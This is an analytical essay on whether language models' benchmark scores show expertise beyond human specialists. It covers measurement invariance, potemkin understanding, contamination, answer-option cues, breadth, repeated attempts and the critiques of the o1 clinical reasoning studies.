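Researchers could instead give the same questions to many models and many people, estimate the baselines and loadings in each group, and compare them. Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many share training data or are modified copies of one another, so the leaderboard has far fewer independent test-takers than that. Estimating these values for people would also be difficult with GPQA, because each specialist answered questions only in their own field.

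Lin's 2026 article cites an analysis of personality questionnaires by Peereboom and colleagues. Models' answers grouped mainly by whether agreeing with a statement raised or lowered the trait score, rather than by the traits the questionnaires were meant to measure.

A model can get a human-looking average on a personality questionnaire, as Sühr and colleagues explain. Many questionnaires ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some statements, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half of the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 points on half of them and 2 on the rest, which averages to 3. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like an ordinary person even if it had no personality.

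The personality results show that invariance between people and models can fail, but not that it fails on every test. Science exams may not fail as badly. A model that always picked the same option on GPQA would score about 25%, so a score of 96% must come from something that tracks the right answers.

Even full invariance would not solve the problem of the imaginary profession. If the knowledge test were invariant, a model's +3 would mean the same amount of knowledge as a person's +3, but we would be just as uncertain about the model's judgement.

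### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam contains a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject, yet teachers trust it to show whether a student understands the whole subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few systematic ways, out of the vast number possible in theory. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can catch the mistake with one well-chosen question.

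The paper formalizes this argument. An *interpretation* of a concept is a rule, f, that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on those questions is identical to f*, so a person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept.

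A small example shows how much the conclusions we can draw from a test depend on the restriction to F_h. If a concept has only ten possible yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer them all, and only one is completely right. Suppose people only ever have the correct interpretation or one of three misconceptions, each of which gives a wrong answer to question 1 or question 2. Then anyone who answers both correctly understands the concept, and the other eight questions are unnecessary. But if a test-taker might have any of the 1,024 interpretations, two right answers leave 256 possibilities, and 255 of those include at least one mistake.

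Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have, and F_h the corresponding set for people. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. This condition is slightly stronger than the argument needs, because it would be enough if people shared every misunderstanding that models can have. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept, they call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

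In this argument, as in the two-skill example, a small sample of someone's performance supports a broad conclusion because human minds combine abilities and mistakes in only a few ways. Exam writers rarely state this assumption, and they rarely need to when the candidates are human.

Some conclusions from a score hold even without the assumption. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this. They object to generalizing from exam questions to other uses of the same concepts, which are usually what people care about.

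### Definitions and their use in seven models

To test whether models have potemkin understanding, the team used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

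The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, they produced an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy. In editing, they changed an example to make it fit or not fit, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. The team took some of the poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and recruited economics PhD students to write the game theory examples for classification.

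Counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure needs some care. Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the team doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. The other two figures are plain error rates. (In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' individual rates still average 0.55.)

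One of the paper's examples is more persuasive than the averages. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third. But when it had to fill in the last word of a poem's third line, which should have rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't. It is hard to imagine that a person who can explain the scheme and hear that the words don't rhyme would choose "soft" in earnest.

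The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea at all. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that text fitted the concept. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's two responses therefore conflicted about a third of the time.

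A further test started from questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins and then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected the answer when grading it. Across the models, the grade was wrong or contradicted the intended answer about 31% of the time. The team reports this as 0.62 on the doubled scale and considers it a lower bound, since a model can also approve its own mistakes.

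### How far the experiment supports the argument

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a sceptical reply to *Potemkin Understanding* on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it may be failing the way people do. The medical students who prepared for a checklist did better on it but worse on a broader rating, which gives the objection some support.

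The experiment can't answer this objection because it had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. The post's author guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly. That seems about right, though he or she understates the models' errors by halving all three failure rates, when the team had doubled only the one for classification.

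The post also criticizes the paper for offering no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone set. The researchers partly anticipated this with a further analysis. They required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more classification questions without a mistake. Adding examples to the keystone set helped only modestly. But the standard was demanding, since a model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 35% of the time.

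The labels for the psychological biases are another weak point. Behavioural scientists annotated 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Judging whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias is partly a matter of opinion, much more so than identifying a rhyme or a dominant strategy. Some of the models' "errors" on these posts may therefore be defensible.

The experiment is decent evidence that these seven models often failed to use concepts they could define. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstood those concepts in ways that people don't, which is what the keystone argument needs. The argument itself doesn't depend on the failure rates, because even if a new model passed every task, an exam designed around human misconceptions could still miss other misunderstandings that only models have.

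All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, well before the models that now score about 96% on GPQA Diamond, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The original results only weakly suggest what a rerun would find. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven that reasoned at length before answering, was more self-consistent than DeepSeek-V3 and somewhat better at classification. But it was no better at generation and clearly worse at editing, with a failure rate of 0.52 against V3's 0.36.

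The nearest recent evidence comes from a different task. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot deliberately falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the simpler models rejected. One such definition concerned a standby component that takes over when a primary component fails. The false version omitted the primary component, so it didn't specify what had to fail. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models missed the gap because they knew enough to fill it. In other cases, a model mentioned the problem in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

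The researchers selected these 78 cases because the reasoning models failed on them, so the cases don't show that reasoning models did worse overall. An experienced engineer who skims a familiar definition might well make the same mistake and supply the missing words, while a novice reading it literally would ask what had failed.

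## Ways to a high score that experts do not use

Long before language models existed, a program could match people's scores on a test without much of the ability behind those scores. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe one written in about 960 lines of Perl code. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

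The program searched each question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify its type, then followed a fixed procedure. For a number series, it checked for arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions, lists of squares and a few other common patterns. If the question asked for letters that would complete two words, it tried entries from a list of 25,143 words. It had no procedure for pictures, number grids or odd-one-out questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing on those. Most questions also had to be reformatted by hand before the program could read them.

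The program averaged 96.27 across 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, with scores from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four. It did well on tests that concentrated on arithmetic and patterns, and badly on tests of language and general knowledge.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that the program was meant to show that IQ tests don't suit machines, not that the program was intelligent. Series-completion questions are useful in an IQ test because people who are good at them tend to be good at many other mental tasks, but the program could do almost nothing except complete series.

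Anyone can read the Perl code to see how the program got its points, but a language model's workings are much harder to read, so researchers usually alter the test and see whether the score falls. A model might outscore experts because it remembers the questions, uses cues in the answer options, knows every subfield moderately well, or makes far more attempts than a person could.

### Recall of questions and source texts

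Language models learn by predicting the next word in large collections of text. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may answer from memory. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) define data contamination as this exposure to test questions during training.

Developers can delete exact copies of a test from the training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of the questions may remain. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models on web text mixed with known numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even one copy measurably affected how well the models predicted the test's text. The largest model had only 344 million parameters,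 so the effect may differ in the far larger models that people use.

There is direct evidence that large models, too, have memorised tests. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs from public software projects. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Memorisation especially helps on this benchmark because some of its automatic checks require details that the task description leaves out. A model that has seen the original fix can supply those details, which a skilled programmer who hasn't seen it would have to guess.

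A new test that replaces a contaminated one can have other flaws. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as such a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new test's tasks are broken.

Researchers can instead change the tasks and see whether the score drops. Lo and Lo did this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, by slightly altering the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, particularly as some models reproduced whole benchmark questions and answers that were not in their input. But the altered tasks may be harder, and it is difficult to tell without programmers' scores on both versions. Both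 models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, which they can't have done by repeating memorised solutions unchanged.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tried to estimate how much memory contributes to medical scores. They showed twelve models only the answer options from exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded most often, on 26.8% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%.

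The researchers then found that the models scored an average of 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. If memory accounted for this whole gap of 7.4 points, removing that advantage from 27% of the questions would lower a model's total score by about 2 points (0.27 × 7.4). On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best models scored 7.7 points above the human expert baseline of 87%, so a loss of 2 points would not erase their lead.

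This estimate could be too high, because a model may work out a question from distinctive options without having seen it, and because easy questions are probably easier both to reconstruct and to answer. It could also be too low, because a model may remember a question's answer but fail to reconstruct the question, in which case memory also raised the 81.0%. The experiment makes it unlikely that memorised questions account for most of the score, but it can't rule out a contribution of more than 2 points.

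A more specific test of memory is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Someone who understands the question can work out the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden option much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions.

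Rewording a question is a weaker check, because a model whose score survives rewording may still be relying on recall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an audit of six models in which accuracy fell when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects with the most contamination. The paper distinguishes memory of exact wording, which rewording disrupts, from a more diffuse memory that only new questions can expose.

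Changing a question's content is more demanding, and some recent models still do worse when it changes. *MamaBench* (2026) altered details in cases from maternal and child health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 25.8% of the altered cases whose originals it had diagnosed correctly, and GPT-5.4 failed on 25.6%. Claude got about 18% of the original cases wrong, so if the altered cases were otherwise equally hard, it would probably have missed up to 18% of them anyway. That leaves an excess of around 8 points or more.

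*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% at predicting what programs would do, but when the researchers altered the programs' inputs, it scored −19.52 on their robustness measure. A near-perfect score therefore didn't guarantee that a model could handle small changes. The smaller GPT-5 Nano held up better, and four models became more accurate on the altered inputs.

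Whether recall makes a score misleading depends on what the model recalls. Remembering the test's questions inflates the score without helping anyone who asks a different question. But the ability to remember textbooks and research papers is real, and models have far more of it than any specialist. A doctor asking about a rare drug interaction may not care whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it. Recall becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the model can handle cases nobody has written about.

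### Cues in the answer options

A multiple-choice question shows the right answer to the test-taker. Someone who couldn't have produced it may still recognise it, rule out the other options, or pick it out because question writers tend to phrase right and wrong answers differently. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an extreme case in which a simple decision tree scored almost 80% on the TruthfulQA benchmark without reading the questions.

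Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. When they hid the questions and showed only the answer options, most models beat random guessing. Every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance.

They also asked the questions without the options, using only questions whose answers a program could grade. To compare the two formats, they calculated how much the options helped beyond guessing. Suppose that a model can answer a share F of the questions unaided and guesses at the rest. With k options per question, its expected score is F + (1 − F)/k. If its actual multiple-choice score is M, the excess is

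E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without seeing the answer options. With four options per question, guessing at random on the questions it missed would raise that to about 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% when they could see the options. If o3 scored 90%, that would be 7 points more than random guessing would explain.

Raman and colleagues call this excess "exploitation", but it also includes ordinary partial knowledge. A chemist who can't name a compound unaided but knows enough chemistry to rule out two of the four options will beat random guessing.

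Hiding the options had a much larger effect in Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical experiment. The twelve models' average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. The two models Google had specialised for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points.

We can't attribute all 31 points to cues. The questions were written for people choosing among listed answers. When a question asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, an open-ended reply can be medically defensible and still differ from the answer key. When Nananukul and Kejriwal checked their grading, a veterinarian with relevant training agreed with 49 of 50 of the judge model's verdicts, but those verdicts concerned whether an answer matched the key. They themselves recommend that future tests accept more than one defensible answer. They also had no physicians answer the open-ended version. Physicians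 would presumably lose points too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would still be ahead.

Another way to disrupt cues is to keep the question but replace the right option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes the correct answer. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) found that this cut models' accuracy by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on a private university-entrance exam. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The large loss on the private exam suggests that memorised questions were not the main cause, because the models are very unlikely to have seen that exam.

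Part of the loss occurs because models tend to avoid choosing "none of the other answers". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the option. An experienced student might do the same, since exam writers often include it as a wrong answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found similar patterns in people and models. The models it tested scored about 63.2% normally and 28.5% when "none of the above" was correct. Extra training designed for such questions raised the second score to 57.7%, presumably by teaching the models more about the format than about the subjects.

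Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" can also produce a bad question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and asked a clinician to check them. The new option was the correct answer in only 68. On those 68, the reasoning models' accuracy fell the least. DeepSeek-R1 dropped by 8.8 percentage points, which is only six questions, and o3-mini by 16.2, while Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, dropped by 38.2.

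By 2026 the strongest models had lost even less in a related experiment. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took several questions on the same topic or passage and pooled all their options into one list. The model had to assign an option to each question and could use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the pool has 20 options, and the chance of guessing all five answers is

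1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million

compared with 1 in 1,024 in the usual format. A model that can recognise the right answer should lose nothing, because that answer is still in the list. A model that relied on eliminating three weak alternatives now has many more to eliminate.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.8 Flash, usual format | Gemini 3.8 Flash, pooled options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 89.8% | 88.6% |
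| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| GPQA | 88.7% | 81.2% |

Scores can change by up to 3 points when the researchers regroup the questions, so the loss on MMLU-Pro could be zero, and the loss on QuALITY is barely more than 3 points. The older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 points on QuALITY. Models kept or improved their QuALITY scores when the researchers filled the pool with irrelevant options, so the longer format did not cause the losses.

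GPQA is the exception among these three. The strongest model lost 7.5 points on it, which suggests that elimination still contributes to its score on the test where "better than the experts" became a common claim. However, Eltahir and colleagues ran the models with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the loss might differ in normal use. GPQA's specialists also had four options, so elimination would make the comparison unfair only if models gain more from it than people do. The experiment didn't test this.

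The researchers also deleted some right answers from the pools and allowed the model to answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 38% of the affected GPQA questions. This matters outside the exam, where the right answer may not be on the list. Eliminating options can take real expertise, and doctors do something similar when they narrow down possible diagnoses. But doctors usually have to come up with those diagnoses themselves, so a multiple-choice score probably overstates how well a model would do with a patient's open-ended problem.

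### Breadth across subfields

A test that covers a whole profession favours a candidate who knows every part of it moderately well. Suppose that an exam gives equal weight to ten subfields, and that each specialist scores 95% in their own and 70% in the other nine. Every specialist's total is then

(95 + 9 × 70)/10 = 72.5%

A model that scores 80% in every subfield scores 80% overall, which is 7.5 points higher than every specialist. But in each subfield, it scores 15 points lower than the specialist a patient with that problem would want to see. If each question had gone to the right specialist, the group would have scored 95%.

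Results from a real exam look similar. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* compared two versions of ChatGPT with the 153 physicians who took Poland's specialist cardiology exam in spring 2025. The physicians averaged 72.5% on its 120 questions, while ChatGPT-4 scored 77.5% and ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2%. ChatGPT-5's lead of about eight questions over the physicians' average was not statistically significant.

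Breadth might explain that gap, but the study can't confirm this because it divided the questions into theoretical and clinical ones, not into subfields. A better experiment would compare the model with experienced specialists in each subfield, such as heart rhythm, using only questions from that subfield. If the model's lead disappeared, breadth would probably explain it. The exam takers were also seeking a specialist qualification, so they may have known less about any one subfield than a doctor who had worked in it for twenty years.

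GPQA partly controlled for breadth of knowledge by asking specialists to answer questions only in their own fields. A model's lead over those specialists can't come just from knowing both physics and chemistry, but it could still come from knowing more branches of chemistry than a chemist does.

Models have broad knowledge, but it doesn't always put them ahead of experts. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 each scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. The questions in MedMCQA come from Indian medical entrance exams and cover 21 subjects. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 83.8% on them, below an expert baseline of 90%.

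Of the four explanations, breadth is the least like a trick. No individual expert has as much breadth, which is valuable to a family doctor with no specialist nearby or a patient whose symptoms involve several organs. The score misleads only if people take "outscored cardiologists on a cardiology exam" to mean that the model has more knowledge of heart rhythm than a heart-rhythm specialist.

### Speed and number of attempts

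Some tests let candidates try repeatedly and keep their best result. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 3% chance of producing an excellent solution, independently of the others. A person who makes five attempts has a 14% chance of finding one, while a model that makes 100 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The model doesn't need more skill per attempt, provided it has a way to identify the best one.

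Programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder work much like this. Contestants write programs for problems such as planning delivery routes, where finding the perfect solution would take too much computing time, and keep improving their programs to raise their scores. Some contests last about four hours and others one or two weeks. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 of these contests into a benchmark and uses the original rankings to place a model among the human contestants.

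Imajuku and colleagues let four models revise their programs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. With four hours per problem, it earned a rating of 2104, which would put it in the top 11.8% of people who had entered at least five contests. The researchers argue that this overstates its skill.

AtCoder's rating formula rewards very good results and does not penalise poor ones, to encourage people to enter contests and take risks, so a few exceptional results can lift an inconsistent contestant's rating. AtCoder also gives a performance score for each contest, usually between 0 and 3500. o4-mini-high averaged 1520, which put it only in the top 22.3%.

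Its results were also much less consistent than those of people with similar ratings. It reached a performance of 2400 on 5.0% of the problems, slightly more than the 4.0% for people rated between 2050 and 2150. But it reached 1600 on only 32.5%, well below the 56.2% for those people and close to the 33.9% for people rated between 1600 and 1700.

A model can also make far more attempts than a person could. In four hours, o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs. When Imajuku and colleagues had it submit essentially its first working program, its average performance was 841, well below the human average of 1260. But this restriction removed feedback as well as extra attempts, and human contestants also test and revise their work.

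A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of attempts. The researchers built a system around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added a search method that made it generate and refine many more candidate programs, about 1,000 in all. On ten of the problems, its average performance rose from 1264 to 1879, and the cost rose from about $11 to $100 per problem. Performance improved more in the short contests (from 1448 to 2285) than in the long ones (from 1079 to 1474).

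Imajuku and colleagues conclude that models struggle to match the more sophisticated solutions that people develop over a week or two. They may be right, but the models had only four hours even on problems from the long contests, so the comparison was partly unfair to them. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the high scores, because the models did no better on contests held before their training data ended than on later ones, and a contest organiser who reviewed 12 of the best programs found no sign of copying. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their specific scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

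Making many attempts is a real ability when they are easy to check. A delivery company can run 1,000 routing programs overnight and use the one with the shortest routes, and it doesn't matter that a human programmer would have written only five. A model can do something similar in a written exam by listing every possibility in one answer, if the rubric adds points for correct items and subtracts none for the rest. The same approach doesn't work for treating a patient, because a doctor can't try 100 treatments and keep the best result.

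## Clinical reasoning: one model above physicians on one test and below them on another

In the best-known comparison between an AI model and physicians, OpenAI's o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five written cases about how to manage a patient, and physicians had a median of 34% (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, 2026). The graders used a rubric that added points for correct items and took none away for wrong ones. A year earlier, other researchers had given the same model a script concordance test, which asks how new information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or plan and scores answers by agreement with an expert panel. On that test, o1-preview scored lower than senior residents.

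The two results come from overlapping research teams. Liam McCoy, the neurology resident who led the script concordance study, also co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Brodeur and Buckley are among McCoy's co-authors.

### Six experiments with o1

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, in five experiments on written cases, and the finished model in a sixth on the records of real emergency patients.

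One experiment used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that developers of diagnostic software have used as a benchmark since the 1950s. For each puzzle, the model wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the patient's illness. The list included the right condition in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. The model outperformed physicians on 101 puzzles they had attempted for an earlier study.

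The model may have read some of these puzzles in training. It succeeded on 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published after, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But judging from the percentages, only 34 puzzles came later, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from memory.

The other written cases included 20 simulated encounters from a teaching programme. The model wrote up its reasoning at four stages, and graders also counted how many dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses it listed from the triage information alone. In five management cases, the model had to say what to do next for a patient. Six diagnostic cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, and researchers have never released them, to keep models from memorising them. In the last set, the model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test.

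The table leaves out the puzzles and the probability estimates. For emergency patients, it gives the share whose list of diagnoses included the right one or a very close one.

| Task | o1-preview or o1 | Physicians | Significant lead for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups with a perfect score | 78 of 80 | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 | Yes |
| Median share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed | 92% | Not significantly lower | No |
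| Management cases, median score | 89% | 34% | Yes |
| Unreleased diagnostic cases, median score | 97% | 74% | No |
| Emergency patients at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | Yes |
| Emergency patients after a doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% and 52.6% | Yes |
| Emergency patients on admission | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% | No |

The result for write-ups is less impressive than it looks, because the ten-point scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning. The physicians' scores came from a 2024 study of 39 doctors at two Boston hospitals. According to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*, GPT-4 outscored the doctors in that study even though it reasoned incorrectly more often.

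On the unreleased cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 20.2 points higher than physicians who used ordinary references, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The interval includes zero, but six cases with one answer each are too few to tell whether o1-preview had no lead or one of about 40 points.

The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The *Science* version drops the word, but its abstract still says the model outperformed the physician baselines in all experiments. Its discussion section qualifies this claim, noting that o1 did not clearly outperform even earlier models on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the unreleased cases.

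### What the management rubric rewards

Li, who publishes as allenlimd, objected to the 89% and 34% figures in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which reprints a letter to *Science*. Li mainly argues that the rubric rewards long lists. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Unnecessary tests lose no points. A physician who named only the eight tests most likely to find the cause might earn eight of the 19 points, or 42%, while a model that listed everything could earn nearly all of them. Li notes an exception in a question about antibiotics, where clinically wrong choices earn zero.

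This is the problem that Hodges and colleagues found with checklists, on which experienced physicians scored below students.

Li's most vivid example comes from the diagnostic puzzles, in which o1-preview had to list possible diagnoses and then choose which tests to order. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, it proposed more than 30 tests and four specialist consultations. The graders scored this plan as "helpful", one step below full marks, on a scale that didn't allow them to deduct points for excess. Li doesn't mention that o1-preview qualified its most invasive suggestion, a bone marrow biopsy, with "if indicated". Even so, a hospital that ordered the whole list would waste a great deal of money and the patient's time.

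The main score on the puzzles also favours long lists of diagnoses, because graders gave full credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list and the prompt did not limit the list's length. On the 101 puzzles that physicians had also attempted, o1-preview's first suggestion was right 66.3% of the time, and one of its first ten was right 81.2% of the time.

Li argues that the model's lead was largest where the scoring rewarded listing and small or absent where it required focused judgement. The evidence for this is mixed. On the unreleased cases, the model had to name exactly three diagnoses and three next steps, and its lead was smaller than on the management cases, which fits Li's argument. But physicians scored 74% on the unreleased cases, so no model could have led by more than 26 points.

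The results on cannot-miss diagnoses fit this explanation less well. Li counts them as a measure of focused judgement, but the score was the share of dangerous conditions that appeared on the list, so a longer list could raise the score but never lower it. If the model's main advantage were listing, it should have scored higher than the physicians on this measure.

The probability estimates don't fit at all, because they don't involve listing anything. Li correctly points out that every group overestimated how likely uncommon conditions were, but the preprint's table shows that o1-preview's average error was smaller than the clinicians' on 11 of the 12 estimates.

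GPT-4's score is another problem for Li's explanation. GPT-4 got only 42% on the same management questions in an earlier study, where it was free to write long lists. So writing at length, as language models generally do, can't be enough to reach 89%. Perhaps o1-preview wrote even longer answers or knew more about what to do. Graders could learn more by scoring answers of equal length.

Li also objects that in five of the six experiments, the physicians' scores came from earlier publications. The 34% comes from the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which enrolled 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. Of these, 27% were residents, so the figure includes physicians still in training. Li's summary says that the earlier physicians answered different cases, but for the management questions they answered the same five cases, and graders used the same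 rubrics.

However, the graders were different people. If the new graders were more generous, that would explain some of the gap between 89% and 34%. Brodeur and colleagues could have checked this by having the new graders rescore some of the physicians' old answers. Generosity is unlikely to explain most of a 55-point gap, particularly as the two new graders largely agreed with each other.

So the rubric probably inflates the gap, but nobody has measured by how much. The 89% score is good evidence that o1-preview could name most of the steps an expert panel thought worthwhile, but poor evidence that it could choose among them, which is a large part of managing a patient.

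### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment avoids several of these problems. The physicians and the models worked on the same patients for the same study, each list had a limit of five diagnoses, and the graders didn't know which lists came from physicians and which from models.

Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients who had been admitted through the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so the sample excludes anyone well enough to go home. The model and two attending internists read the same text from each patient's record at three stages: triage by a nurse, evaluation by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other internists read the complete records, including later visits, agreed on each patient's final diagnosis, and then graded the lists of diagnoses that the model and the first two internists had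 given.

At triage, o1 included the right diagnosis or a very close one for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. On admission it did so for 62, compared with 60 and 53. (Li describes these as cases where o1 put the right diagnosis first, but the graders gave credit for it anywhere among the five.)

The limit of five diagnoses makes it unlikely that longer lists explain the model's whole lead, but they could explain part of it if the physicians often wrote fewer than five.

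The blinding mostly worked. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists, guessed the source correctly for 15.2%, and guessed wrong for only about 1%. The other grader guessed even less often and was right about half the time. Any favouritism could therefore have affected only a minority of the scores.

Li finds it most informative that the model's lead shrank as information accumulated, and takes this to mean that o1 has an edge only when there is little information. But the preprint's description of the records suggests another explanation. By the second stage, the text included the emergency doctor's account of their decision-making, and by admission it included the admitting team's assessment and plan. Anyone reading it could see what the treating doctors thought was wrong with the patient. The lead may have shrunk because the records increasingly contained the answer, in which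 case the admission scores are weak evidence about anyone's reasoning.

The triage comparison is therefore the most useful one, though even there the nurse had recorded a presumptive diagnosis. It supports the claim that o1, given a short written record of a patient who will need admission, suggested the right diagnosis more often than two internists did. The internists did not examine or speak to the patients, and there were only two of them, so the result can't show how o1 compares with internists in general, let alone emergency physicians.

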